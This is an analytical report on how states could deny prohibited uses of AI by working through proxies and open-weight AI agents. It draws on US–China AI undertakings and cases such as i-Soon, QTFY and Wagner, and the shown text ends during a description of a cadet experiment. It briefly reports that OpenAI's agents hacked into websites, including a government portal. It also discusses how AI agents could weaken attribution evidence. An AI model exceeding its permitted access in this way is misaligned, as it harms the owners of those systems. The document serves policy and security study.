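# How states could deny prohibited uses of AI through proxies and open-weight models

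## What would a state be denying, and what has been promised so far?

In international politics, a proxy is a person, company or group outside a government that acts for a state or with its backing. Contractors, militias and criminal gangs have all served as proxies. A state that works through a proxy hopes to gain plausible deniability, meaning it can deny its role and no one can show that it is lying.

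This old practice bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have begun to make each other promises about it. Some of these are use-based commitments, in which a state promises not to use AI for a stated purpose but accepts no limit on building or releasing models. A limit on building very large models can be checked physically, because training them takes data centres, chips and a great deal of electricity. A state that makes only a promise about use can keep all of these. The same model can write a firm's software and look for security holes in a foreign network, so compliance depends entirely on what people do with it, and a state can pay somebody else to do the forbidden part.

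AI agents and open-weight models make this easier. An AI agent is an AI system that plans a series of actions and carries them out using software tools, with little human input. It can scan a network for weak spots, try a way in, read the error message and try another. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) anyone can download and run on their own computers. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can log customers' requests and cut off those who misuse it, but it has no such log for copies that people download and run themselves.

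### An invented case

Suppose that state A has promised not to use AI agents to attack other states' water and power systems. A company in A, whose customers include A's intelligence service, downloads an open-weight model and runs it as an agent on servers it rents in state C. The agent disrupts a water utility in state B. B's government suspects A and wants to say so publicly. It must prove four things, each of which depends on the one before.

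B must first show that the intruder used AI, because A's promise concerns AI agents. A team of people who shut off the pumps by hand would not have broken it, whatever other rules they broke. The utility's machines hold log-ins, commands and files, but skilled people with good scripts can leave much the same evidence. The pace of the work may suggest an agent but doesn't prove that one was used. A can answer that the incident was an ordinary crime or a technical fault. It can also dispute definitions, for example by suggesting that somebody only asked a chatbot for help with some code, which A never promised to prevent.

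B must then find out who ran the agent. It can trace the intrusion from the utility to servers in C, but a hosting firm under C's law holds the records of who rented them, so B needs C's help. Renting computing power abroad is not unusual. Chinese companies can do so in overseas data centres, and the US Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to restrict their access to advanced chips there, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the interview that AsiaOne reported, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks. Even a correct claim of that kind identifies only the model's developer, not who used it. A can say that anyone could have downloaded the model and rented the servers, or that B has fallen for a false flag, an operation made to look like someone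 else's work.

If B traces the agent to the company, it must still show whom the company was working for. A contract with A's intelligence service proves a business relationship but not that this job was part of it, since the company has other customers. A can say that one of them ordered the attack, or that a few employees were earning money on the side. A can also easily express outrage and open an investigation, which may keep the company's files out of B's reach for years.

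A can still dispute what its government ordered or knew. It could claim that the service commissioned only a study of weaknesses in water systems and that nobody asked for an attack. It could also claim that a junior officer exceeded his authority, or that the AI agent was told to look around and broke something in the process.

The excuse about the agent is more plausible than it once was. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its own agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An accuser therefore has to take seriously that this particular denial may be true. It also matters whether A gave an order, knew and stayed silent, or failed to look, because the legal tests for holding a state responsible differ on how much direction they require.

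A needs only one of these doubts to remain. Suppose, for illustration, that B's analysts are 90% sure that the intruder used AI, 90% sure of the operator given that, and 90% sure of each of the two remaining steps given the ones before it. Their confidence in the whole accusation is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. It can be higher if one good piece of evidence supports several steps. An intercepted message in which the intelligence service tells the company to send its agent against the utility would come close to proving the whole accusation, but B might hesitate to publish it for fear of revealing how it intercepts messages.

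The term "attribution" has three meanings in such cases. Technical attribution means identifying, from forensic evidence, the machines, people or group behind an operation. In the invented case, it could lead B to the company, but not necessarily further. Political attribution is a government's public statement that another state was behind an operation. B's leaders can make one whenever they judge the evidence good enough, including evidence they keep secret. Legal attribution is a finding that conduct counts in law as the act of a state, which here depends on the relationship between A and the company. Much of the argument after a real incident comes from switching between these meanings. For example, B may make a political statement and A may reply that no court would accept the evidence, and both may be right.

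### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries with the most advanced AI have made no promise as specific as A's. They have made a handful of statements, most of them in 2026. Some are much more demanding than others, and not all were put in writing.

The earliest promise concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Software could still sort radar data or advise a commander, as long as a person makes the decision. People therefore overstate the promise when they describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

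Talks under President Donald Trump began with a different concern, misuse by non-state actors. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. In September the two governments held a first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

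Xi then came to Washington. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet listing the outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes these passages and points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese foreign ministry described the same two outcomes but still called the technology AI.

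The missing definition is a serious gap. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in comments carried by The Straits Times whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, meanwhile wrote in a post that Stan quotes that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

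Bessent gave the fullest description of the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents but, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted, did not say whether it was working yet.

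Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The most substantial result became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. According to AsiaOne, he first spoke of "any military decisions", then said in the same sentence that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. A drone that picks its own target would breach the first version, but it may be allowed under the two narrower ones if a general has approved the operation it is part of.

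The understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no text to show what was agreed. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In the Chinese account of the meeting, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described but much vaguer, and the passage does not mention military decisions.

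The other results from Shenzhen were less substantial. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported, without further detail, that Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms. The Chinese summary included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On the exchange due in November, Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. At the end of the month, it was still unclear whether officials had also held a separate session.

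Sorted by what they require, the undertakings look like this:

| Date | Undertaking | Form | Does it restrict a use of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement | Yes, for one decision |
| May 2026 | Protocol to keep powerful models from "non-state bad actors" | Plan that Bessent announced | No; it concerns access to models |
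| September 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits; incident channel | Published summaries from each government | No; it sets up talks and a line of communication |
| 10 November 2026 | Exchange of practices on testing and human judgment | Speech by Bessent | No; it describes planned talks |
| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account | Yes, if his account is accurate |

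### Would the invented case break any of these promises?

If A and B were the United States and China, in either order, the attack on the water utility would probably violate none of the promises in the table. It has no connection with nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is about military decisions, and the operator here is a private company. Even if the company counted as part of A's armed forces, an employee who chose the target and started the agent would supply the human involvement that Bessent described. Promises of human control govern how a state makes its own decisions, and a state can keep them fully while someone it pays uses an AI agent to do serious harm.

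No reported wording from either government mentions proxies. The May plan comes closest because it concerns actors outside government, but it treats them as a danger to both countries. Bessent described the aim as making sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*. A company that works for one of the two governments is a different problem, and trying to withhold models from it doesn't help when it can download one. The omission was avoidable, since the 2015 US–China pledge on commercial hacking covered theft that a government "knowingly supports" as well as theft by its own staff.

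An unwritten promise also allows a denial that A did not have in the invented case. China or a later American administration could say that Xi never agreed to what Bessent described. Before B had produced any log files, it would be arguing about whether the rule existed.

The incident channel might still help. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considered a case in which AI agents accidentally get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A working line would at least let someone offer that assurance within the hour, which could stop a crisis after a real accident. In the invented case, the official in A would use the line to give the same assurance, but B would be no better able to tell whether it was true.

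## Which proxies have states used, and how were the sponsors identified?

Governments in B's position have seldom obtained proof quickly, but in most of the cases below someone eventually connected the proxy to a state. The decisive evidence usually came from dealings between people, such as a contract, a payment, a chat or an email account used for more than one purpose. Weapons and malicious software revealed the sponsor less often.

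### How close do states stand to their proxies?

The amount of evidence available depends on how closely the state and the proxy work together. Tim Maurer, a researcher on cyber policy, distinguished three such relationships in his book *Cyber Mercenaries*, which Mannan (2020) reviewed in *Projecting Power*. Maurer defined a proxy as an intermediary that carries out or directly contributes to an offensive cyber action that a beneficiary knowingly enables, "whether actively or passively".

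Maurer called the closest relationship between a state and a proxy "delegation", in which the state hires the proxy, sets its tasks and supervises it. His model case is the United States, whose Cyber Command screens contractors before hiring them, requires top-secret clearances and forbids remote work. Even so, a contractor has its own interests and may take risks that the state does not want.

In orchestration, the state gives money, tools or ideas to a group that already shares its goals, so it can supervise the group less. In sanctioning (here meaning approving, not punishing), the state knows what the hackers are doing and lets them continue. Maurer (2018) also called this "passively supporting" them in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies*. He treated the three as regions on a spectrum, and a state can move a group from one to another.

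Hiding its role is only one reason a state might use a proxy. Mannan also lists a shortage of skilled recruits, lower cost and the hope that hackers with government ties won't attack government agencies. The American contractors are publicly known. A contract between an intelligence service and a hacking company therefore doesn't by itself show that the state meant to deny anything.

A company that serves as a state's proxy can also do legitimate work. In 2016 hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and took $81 million. US prosecutors later charged a man who worked for Chosun Expo, which they described as a front for the North Korean government. According to Mannan's account of their complaint, a manager and a political attaché supervised the staff, but the company also sold ordinary programming services to clients. Chosun Expo resembles the company in the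 invented case, whose other customers gave A an excuse.

In *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) drew on Maurer's work to sort the groups around Russia by how close they are to the state. Russia's intelligence services commission the closest groups, which keep some freedom in how they do the job. Ransomware gangs such as Conti, which lock victims' files and demand payment, are in the middle, as are volunteer groups such as Killnet. Commercial enablers, such as hosting firms and cryptocurrency services that will knowingly serve criminals, are the furthest from the state. People who run influence campaigns can fall anywhere in this range.

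The order is loose. Chatham House, the London institute that published the paper, places ideological volunteers in the middle even though they largely direct themselves, because their attacks have generally suited Moscow and state-linked media have publicised them. Its definition of a cyber proxy covers groups under state "direction, sponsorship or alignment". That definition is useful for mapping threats but too broad for accusing a state, because it includes groups that share a government's aims but have never heard from it and don't act for it or with its backing.

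Investigators often can't tell from outside whether a state assigned a group's actions. Hakmeh and colleagues note that public evidence often shows only that the actions suit the state. Security teams at Google, Microsoft and Recorded Future look at whom a group attacks and when, whether it shares servers or tools with known state hackers, and how it responds to the government's priorities. They then say how confident they are, and avoid claiming that a state is in command unless the evidence is overwhelming.

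The evidence also depends on the state's relationship with its proxy. Delegation tends to produce contracts, invoices and instructions, and orchestration tends to leave at least some sign of support. A state that merely tolerates a group may leave almost no evidence for an accuser, who would have to show that officials knew what the group was doing and did not act.

### Contractors: i-Soon

In February 2024 an unknown person posted several hundred internal files from the Chinese hacking contractor Anxun Information Technology, better known as i-Soon, on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The files included contracts, sales material and staff chats. Investigators can rarely get this kind of evidence from a victim's network, because the contractor's dealings with its customers take place elsewhere.

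In March 2025, US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. According to the Justice Department (2025), the hacking ran from about 2016 to about 2023. i-Soon allegedly sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the police and of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. Its fee was roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It also trained police employees to hack without its help. The targets included a large religious organisation in the United States, a Hong Kong newspaper and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia.

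Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon carried out some intrusions at the ministries' request and others on its own initiative, looking for a buyer afterwards. Much of the wider Chinese market worked the same way. Contractors broke into whatever they could, sold the government what it would take, and offered the rest elsewhere. A price list can therefore prove that the state was a regular customer without showing whether it requested a particular break-in.

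In a companion case, prosecutors traced the servers behind a late-2024 intrusion into the US Treasury to an account that Yin Kecheng, a Chinese freelancer, had set up with associates. Another hacker, Zhou Shuai, allegedly sold data that Yin had stolen, some of it through i-Soon. According to the Justice Department, only some of their customers had connections to the Chinese government or military. So even a very good technical attribution to Yin would not establish who had wanted the Treasury's files.

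A Chinese embassy spokesman called the American allegations a smear. All twelve defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and an indictment is only an accusation. The leak independently supports the claim that i-Soon was a government supplier, but it doesn't prove every intrusion on the list.

### Contractors: QTFY

In August 2026, the FBI seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The Justice Department (2026) attributed the platforms to QTFY, a group it described as state-sponsored and employed by a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology.

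QScan searched the internet for vulnerable equipment and could break into it automatically. QTFY used it to take over home routers, cameras and other devices, which became relays in QTRouter. An operator in China could send traffic through a chain of these relays and rented servers, so that an attack seemed to come from a household near the victim. An FBI official said in The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* that QTFY had exploited devices in more than 130 countries. The owners didn't know their devices were being used, and an investigator who traced an attack only to the last address would have accused one of them.

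The Bureau, a newsletter that reported on the FBI's sworn affidavit, describes how agents traced hackers to a group of Google accounts. In August 2019 the hackers twice tried to exploit a flaw in equipment that protected a NASA server, but NASA had already fixed it. Records showed that someone had leased the IP address used in the attacks through an account that listed two Gmail addresses and the name of a man in Changsha, China. The FBI served search warrants on Google in 2020 and 2021 and found five connected accounts. Shared recovery addresses and browser cookies indicated that the same person was using several of them. The accounts also held years of complaints from organisations whose networks the hackers had probed.

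Small payments also helped identify sponsors. In February 2022, one QTFY account paid $85.70 through PayPal for the domain *qt-team.com*, whose name itself suggested a link to QTFY. The account used a debit card from the Agricultural Bank of China and an internet connection in Jiangsu, the province where Nanjing is.

Much of this depended on the hackers' use of American services. Google had to answer a US search warrant, and the domain payment went to a company in Arizona. Unlike B in the invented case, the FBI could get many of the records it needed in its own country. A more careful contractor would have paid for servers and email accounts in countries that don't answer American warrants.

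The records led to a company, and other evidence linked it to the Chinese state. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* reports that the company received payments from the MSS, which American investigators took as a sign that it had hacked "on behalf of" China. A joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), lists business relationships with two MSS units, one of which had two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. QTFY's members included former soldiers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), who used their contacts to win work. The agencies also found distinctive user-agent strings, the short labels software uses to identify itself to a website. These indicated that government personnel in four parts of China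 had used QTRouter alongside QTFY's own staff.

A researcher at the network company Lumen supported part of this, telling The Hacker News that Nanjing Xinjiuwei had both the MSS and the PLA as customers. But Lumen had been working with the FBI for about a year, so its view is not fully independent.

Tracing an attack to QTFY's system would not by itself show who carried it out or ordered it. The company also had customers outside government, as The Record reported, and it sold access to its system as well as using it. To prove that the MSS ordered the scan of a given hospital, investigators would need to match a payment or a user to that scan.

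American officials also overstated one part of the case. The Justice Department's announcement listed the US Senate, NASA and the Federal Reserve among the "victims" of QTFY's intrusions, but the timeline that the FBI, NSA and CNMF published the same day lists a scan of the Senate in March 2026 and a failed attempt to get in. The department later issued a correction, and the updated report in The Hacker News quotes it as calling these institutions "targets". Other coverage still uses the word "victims", including Outlook India's *China Rejects US ‘State-Sponsored Hacking’ Charge, Accuses Washington Of Double Standards*.

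The correction matters because a government that accuses another of hacking its legislature should be right about whether the hackers got in. But it doesn't affect the other allegations. The three agencies wrote that QTFY had taken data from more than 300 organisations in May 2024, and according to The Bureau, QTFY entered three Energy Department laboratories that September.

The day after the announcement, before the correction, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that the American statement "lacks evidence", according to Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*. He also raised China's accusation that the NSA had attacked the country's National Time Service Center, and complained that Washington had never responded to it.

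No court has tried the QTFY case. A judge approved the domain seizures, but that required only probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof needed for a criminal conviction. Both tools stopped working after the seizures because the programmers had written the domain names into them, according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network behind attacks on NASA*.

The earliest activity in the agencies' timeline dates from May 2018, more than eight years before the public accusation. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren 2026) lists shorter periods for two earlier networks of hijacked devices. The KV network operated for nearly two years before US authorities disrupted it, and Raptor Train for more than four. Raptor Train also came from a contractor, Integrity Technology Group of Beijing, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized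 Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. These periods end with public action, but investigators may have known about the hackers earlier. The FBI had been following QTFY since at least 2019, and investigators can have good reasons to keep watching before they go public.

### Criminals: Yahoo and the Leyton fire

A contractor looks like a business, but criminals have their own motives, which makes it easier for a state that uses them to blame them alone.

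In 2014 hackers stole data on about 500 million Yahoo accounts. In March 2017 US prosecutors announced charges against two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and two hackers the officers had allegedly used. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals. Prosecutors alleged that the officers protected him instead of arresting him, and that he also used his access to Yahoo to search for gift-card and credit-card numbers for his own profit. A Kremlin spokesman denied that any Russian agency had taken part in illegal hacking.

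The other hacker, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada, where police arrested him. He pleaded guilty in a US court in November 2017 and admitted breaking into mailboxes for one of the officers, who paid him by the mailbox. His lawyers said he had not known whom he was working for. His plea makes that part of the case stronger than an indictment alone, but the allegations about the officers and the main Yahoo breach remained untested in court because the other defendants were in Russia.

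In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organised the attack from Britain, had been in contact on Telegram with an account linked to Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. He and another man pleaded guilty to offences under the National Security Act, and in July 2025 a jury at the Old Bailey convicted three others of arson. Moscow denied any involvement.

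The police had many phone messages as evidence and were able to arrest the suspects, who lived in their jurisdiction. In the messages, the handler complained that Earl had rushed the job without his approval, an example of the principal–agent problem. The convictions link the fire to Wagner but do not establish who in Moscow, if anyone, approved this particular target. A criminal trial of five men also could not hold Russia itself legally responsible.

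Both cases moved faster than the Chinese ones. The Yahoo charges came about three years after the breach, and the Leyton verdicts came sixteen months after the fire. An important reason is that the sponsor had used people whom police could arrest, while i-Soon's staff had no need to leave China.

### Volunteers: Killnet and similar groups

Killnet became known in 2022, when it declared support for Russia's war and began knocking foreign websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Its targets included the public websites of American airports. The attacks were mostly short and crude, but the group publicised them eagerly.

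There is no public proof that the Russian state directed Killnet. Hakmeh and colleagues place it among groups that have worked with varying degrees of tacit approval or ideological agreement, some of which act entirely on their own. They also describe hackers who change names, split and merge, or claim attacks that somebody else carried out, so a claim of responsibility is weak evidence even of who did the hacking. A decade earlier, Canfil (2016) similarly wrote in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that public sources usually contain few signs connecting patriotic hackers to a government.

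Such groups are not always independent. In December 2025 US prosecutors alleged that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had founded, funded and directed CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, which presented itself as a group of patriotic volunteers. The group had tampered with controls at American water systems, causing the loss of hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. If the prosecutors are right, its relationship with the Russian state was much closer to delegation than it looked. The two groups seemed similar from outside, and the public did not learn of the alleged difference for about three years.

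Volunteers also make a carefully worded denial possible. Canfil records that after hackers leaked emails from the US Democratic Party in 2016, President Vladimir Putin praised the leaks as a public good but said that Russia had not been behind them "on a state level". That wording doesn't rule out Russians acting on their own, so evidence that the hackers were Russian would not refute his denial.

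### Armed groups: Wagner and the Houthis

The best-known court rulings on proxies concern armed groups, such as the Contras in Nicaragua and the Bosnian Serb forces. In two more recent cases, the evidence came from sources other than court rulings.

Wagner sent fighters to several African countries, including Sudan from 2017 and Libya from 2019. In January 2020 Putin said that any Russians fighting in Libya did not represent the Russian state and received no money from it. That year the US military published satellite images of Russian aircraft and equipment in Libya, which it said were supporting Wagner. Such equipment is hard to explain as a private purchase.

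The most candid evidence came from the sponsors. Yevgeny Prigozhin had sued journalists who linked him to Wagner, but in September 2022 he announced that he had founded it. In June 2023, days after Wagner's short-lived mutiny, Putin said that the state had fully financed the group. He gave a figure of about 86 billion roubles for the year to May 2023, a period of heavy fighting in Ukraine. His statement makes the earlier denial about Libya very hard to believe, but it does not show who paid for what in Africa, and investigators cannot count on similar admissions in other cases.

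In Yemen, the weapons were the best evidence of who the sponsor was. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of the north, fired missiles at Saudi Arabia in 2017. A panel of experts that reports to the UN Security Council inspected the debris and compared its dimensions, design and markings with those of known Iranian weapons. In January 2018 it concluded that the missiles were of Iranian origin and had entered Yemen after the Security Council imposed an arms embargo in 2015. Iran denied supplying them.

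Panel members also traced individual components in later investigations, which was slow but did not require a confession or a spy. They could take a serial number from an engine or sensor in a downed drone and ask the manufacturer who had bought it. The buyer's records might then lead to a trading company, and in some cases onward to Iran.

The panel found that Iran had failed to take the necessary steps to prevent the supply of the missiles. It did not find that the Iranian government had sent them, because it could not identify who had shipped them. A failure to prevent supply is easier to establish, and it may be enough where the rule requires a state to prevent something as well as to refrain from doing it.

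The periods in the table are approximate and run from the first known act to the first strong public evidence, which is sometimes only an accusation.

| Case | Alleged or proven tie to the state | Evidence that exposed it | The state's answer | Time until public evidence | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | Sold stolen data to Chinese police and intelligence bureaus | Leaked company files | China called the US allegations a smear | 8 years (2016–2024) | Leak; US indictment, with defendants at large |
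| QTFY | Received MSS payments; MSS and PLA named as customers | Email accounts, payments, user-agent strings | China said the statement "lacks evidence" | 8 years (2018–2026) | FBI affidavit; seizure warrant, no trial |
| Yahoo | FSB officers allegedly used two criminal hackers | Investigation and arrest of one hacker | Russia denied it | 3 years (2014–2017) | One guilty plea; charges against the officers untested |
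| Leyton fire | Organiser worked for an account linked to Wagner | Phone messages, arrests | Russia denied it | 16 months (2024–2025) | Guilty pleas and jury verdicts in a British court |
| Killnet | None proven | The group's own statements | No tie to answer for | No public proof | Analysts' judgement |
| CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn | GRU allegedly founded, funded and directed it | US criminal investigation | Russia generally denies state hacking | 3 years (2022–2025) | US indictment |
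| Wagner in Africa | State funding of the group | Satellite images; Putin's statement | Denied in 2020, funding admitted in 2023 | 3 to 6 years (2017 to 2020 or 2023) | Public admission, with no figures for Africa |
| Houthi missiles | Iranian-made weapons | Debris, markings, component records | Iran denied supplying them | 6 months (July 2017–January 2018) | UN expert panel, not a court |

Investigators at least partly solved every case in the table, so the table makes exposure look more likely than it is. A sponsor that paid in cash, kept its contractor in its own country and never suffered a leak wouldn't appear there. An eight-year wait may be more typical of contractors who got caught than of contractors in general.

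### What would survive if the tool were an AI model?

If Nanjing Xinjiuwei had used an AI agent in place of QScan, the evidence of its relationship with the MSS would have changed very little. The MSS would still have paid the company, and former soldiers would still have found contracts through old colleagues. An AI agent isn't a proxy under the typologies above. Hakmeh and colleagues expressly exclude automated systems from theirs, and somebody has to obtain the agent, give it a target and pay for the machine it runs on.

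The agent would also need a route to its victims. If it connected directly from an office in Nanjing, the victim could see where it came from, so the company would still want hijacked routers, rented servers and domain names. Investigators could trace these, as they did in the QTFY case. An agent might help the company hide by setting up new servers more often or keeping its accounts apart more consistently than a person does. Good automation could prevent lapses like the reused Gmail address.

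Evidence from style would weaken more. Analysts connect operations partly through shared tools and timing. QTFY, for example, wrote its own software and put its initials on it. If several groups use the same downloaded model, analysts can infer little from it about who is behind an attack. An agent can also work at any hour, so timing becomes less informative, and habits in its code may come from the model rather than the operator. The choice of targets remains informative, although an operator can choose targets to implicate someone else.

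AI models have no good equivalent of the Houthi missile parts. The UN panel could trace an engine by its serial number because each engine was a separate object that someone had sold. Every copy of a model file is identical, so investigators have no serial number to follow from the maker to a buyer. The chips that ran the model do have serial numbers, but they are in a data centre that the victim never gets to inspect.

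The number of people involved may matter most in identifying a sponsor. i-Soon had technicians and salespeople who could copy its files, and Yahoo's attackers needed a man in Canada who could be imprisoned. If one operator with an AI agent can do the work of ten hackers, there are nine fewer people who might leak information, quarrel over pay or plead guilty. A sponsor could also keep such a small team in its own country. AI would reduce the number of people less for an attack like the Leyton fire, because an agent can recruit an arsonist online but a person still has to set the fire.

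AI could also make volunteers harder to distinguish from proxies. A few volunteers with a capable AI agent might do the kind of damage to a water system that prosecutors have attributed to a GRU operation. The government they support might have nothing to do with it, or might know about it and choose not to stop it. An accuser who treated the severity of an attack as a sign of state backing would then blame some governments that weren't involved and clear some that were.

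AI agents could leave clearer evidence for investigators. People often instruct an agent in ordinary language, and the software around it may keep a record of those instructions and of each step the agent took. If investigators seized the operator's computer, they might find a sentence that names the target and explains what the customer wants. Ordinary malware seldom contains anything so clear. But an operator who runs the model on a private machine can delete the record at any time.

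## Why do states deny what most observers already believe?

A denial can be useful even when it convinces nobody, because other governments have more room to decide how to react as long as the accused government admits nothing. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) use the term "implausible deniability" for cases where a sponsor's role is apparent but the sponsor doesn't acknowledge it.

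Cormac and Aldrich argue that in many famous covert operations, states denied what most observers already believed. In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as ones for which the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". Yet American newspapers reported that the CIA was training Cuban exiles before it landed them at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and President Ronald Reagan hinted openly that he was arming the Afghan resistance. In 1964 British officials called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it, and "deniable" if there was real evidence but ministers could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Operations that stayed secret are missing from this history, as Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge, so it cannot show how common such implausible denials are.

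Poznansky (2022), in *Revisiting plausible deniability*, separates a state's denial that it sponsored an operation from a leader's denial that he knew about it. In the invented case, A's president could stop denying that the state was involved but still deny that he knew, by blaming the intelligence service.

### What does an unconvincing denial achieve?

An open admission puts pressure on the victim to respond. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria and then said nothing about it in public for over a decade. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and did not retaliate. If Israel had boasted about the strike, the Syrian government would have found it much harder to do nothing.

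Both sides may therefore want to keep up the pretence. Austin Carson, a political scientist who studied covert intervention in the Korean War, called this "tacit collusion". In that war, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. The Americans could hear Russian on the radio, but neither government publicised the Soviet role, since open fighting might have forced them into a larger war. Cormac and Aldrich summarise Carson's argument as saying that the shared pretence reduced the pressure to escalate. They also apply it to Syria in February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces and Moscow's failure to acknowledge them helped to defuse the crisis.

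A covert operation may also work as a threat if the victim can see through it. When Britain ran a covert campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s, President Gamal Abdel Nasser knew about it and sent the campaign's leaders a Christmas card. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan resistance, because a denial would have removed an incentive for Moscow to negotiate. But when British special forces raided Indonesian territory in the 1960s, partly as a warning, communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids didn't have the intended effect.

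Official silence can protect an ally too. Unnamed American officials told reporters about drone strikes in Yemen and said the Yemeni government had consented to them. Washington never formally acknowledged Yemen's part, so it technically kept its pledge to hide it. When an alliance is the target of a denied operation, its members must agree on what happened before they act together, and the denial gives reluctant members a reason to wait. De Buchet (2025), in *Crisis of Secrecy*, argues that better attribution has strengthened NATO's collective response, and that Russia has adapted by using physical operations that others can identify but it doesn't acknowledge.

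States also deny their conduct because an admission could be used against them in court. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice said that it could treat senior officials' statements against their own state's interest as a form of admission. A government that expects a lawsuit therefore has good reason not to admit the facts, even if they have been widely reported.

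All these explanations assume that states are managing risks abroad. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, argues instead that covert action serves the stories about threats that matter to the audiences a government depends on for power. Both motives can be behind the same operation, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart. Carson's account is also easiest to support with crises that stayed contained, but nobody can know whether an open admission would have made those crises worse.

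### An experiment with military cadets

Experiments avoid part of that problem. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The survey randomly identified the attacker as the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The attack was either armed or cyber. Cadets then chose one response from a list that included armed operations, cyber operations and sanctions, each against either a state or the insurgents. They could also denounce the attack or do nothing.

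Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it used armed force after a cyberattack or targeted the sponsor after a proxy's attack. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed attack. When the attackers were insurgents, 27.5% escalated, compared with 13.5% when the attacker was the Iranian army.

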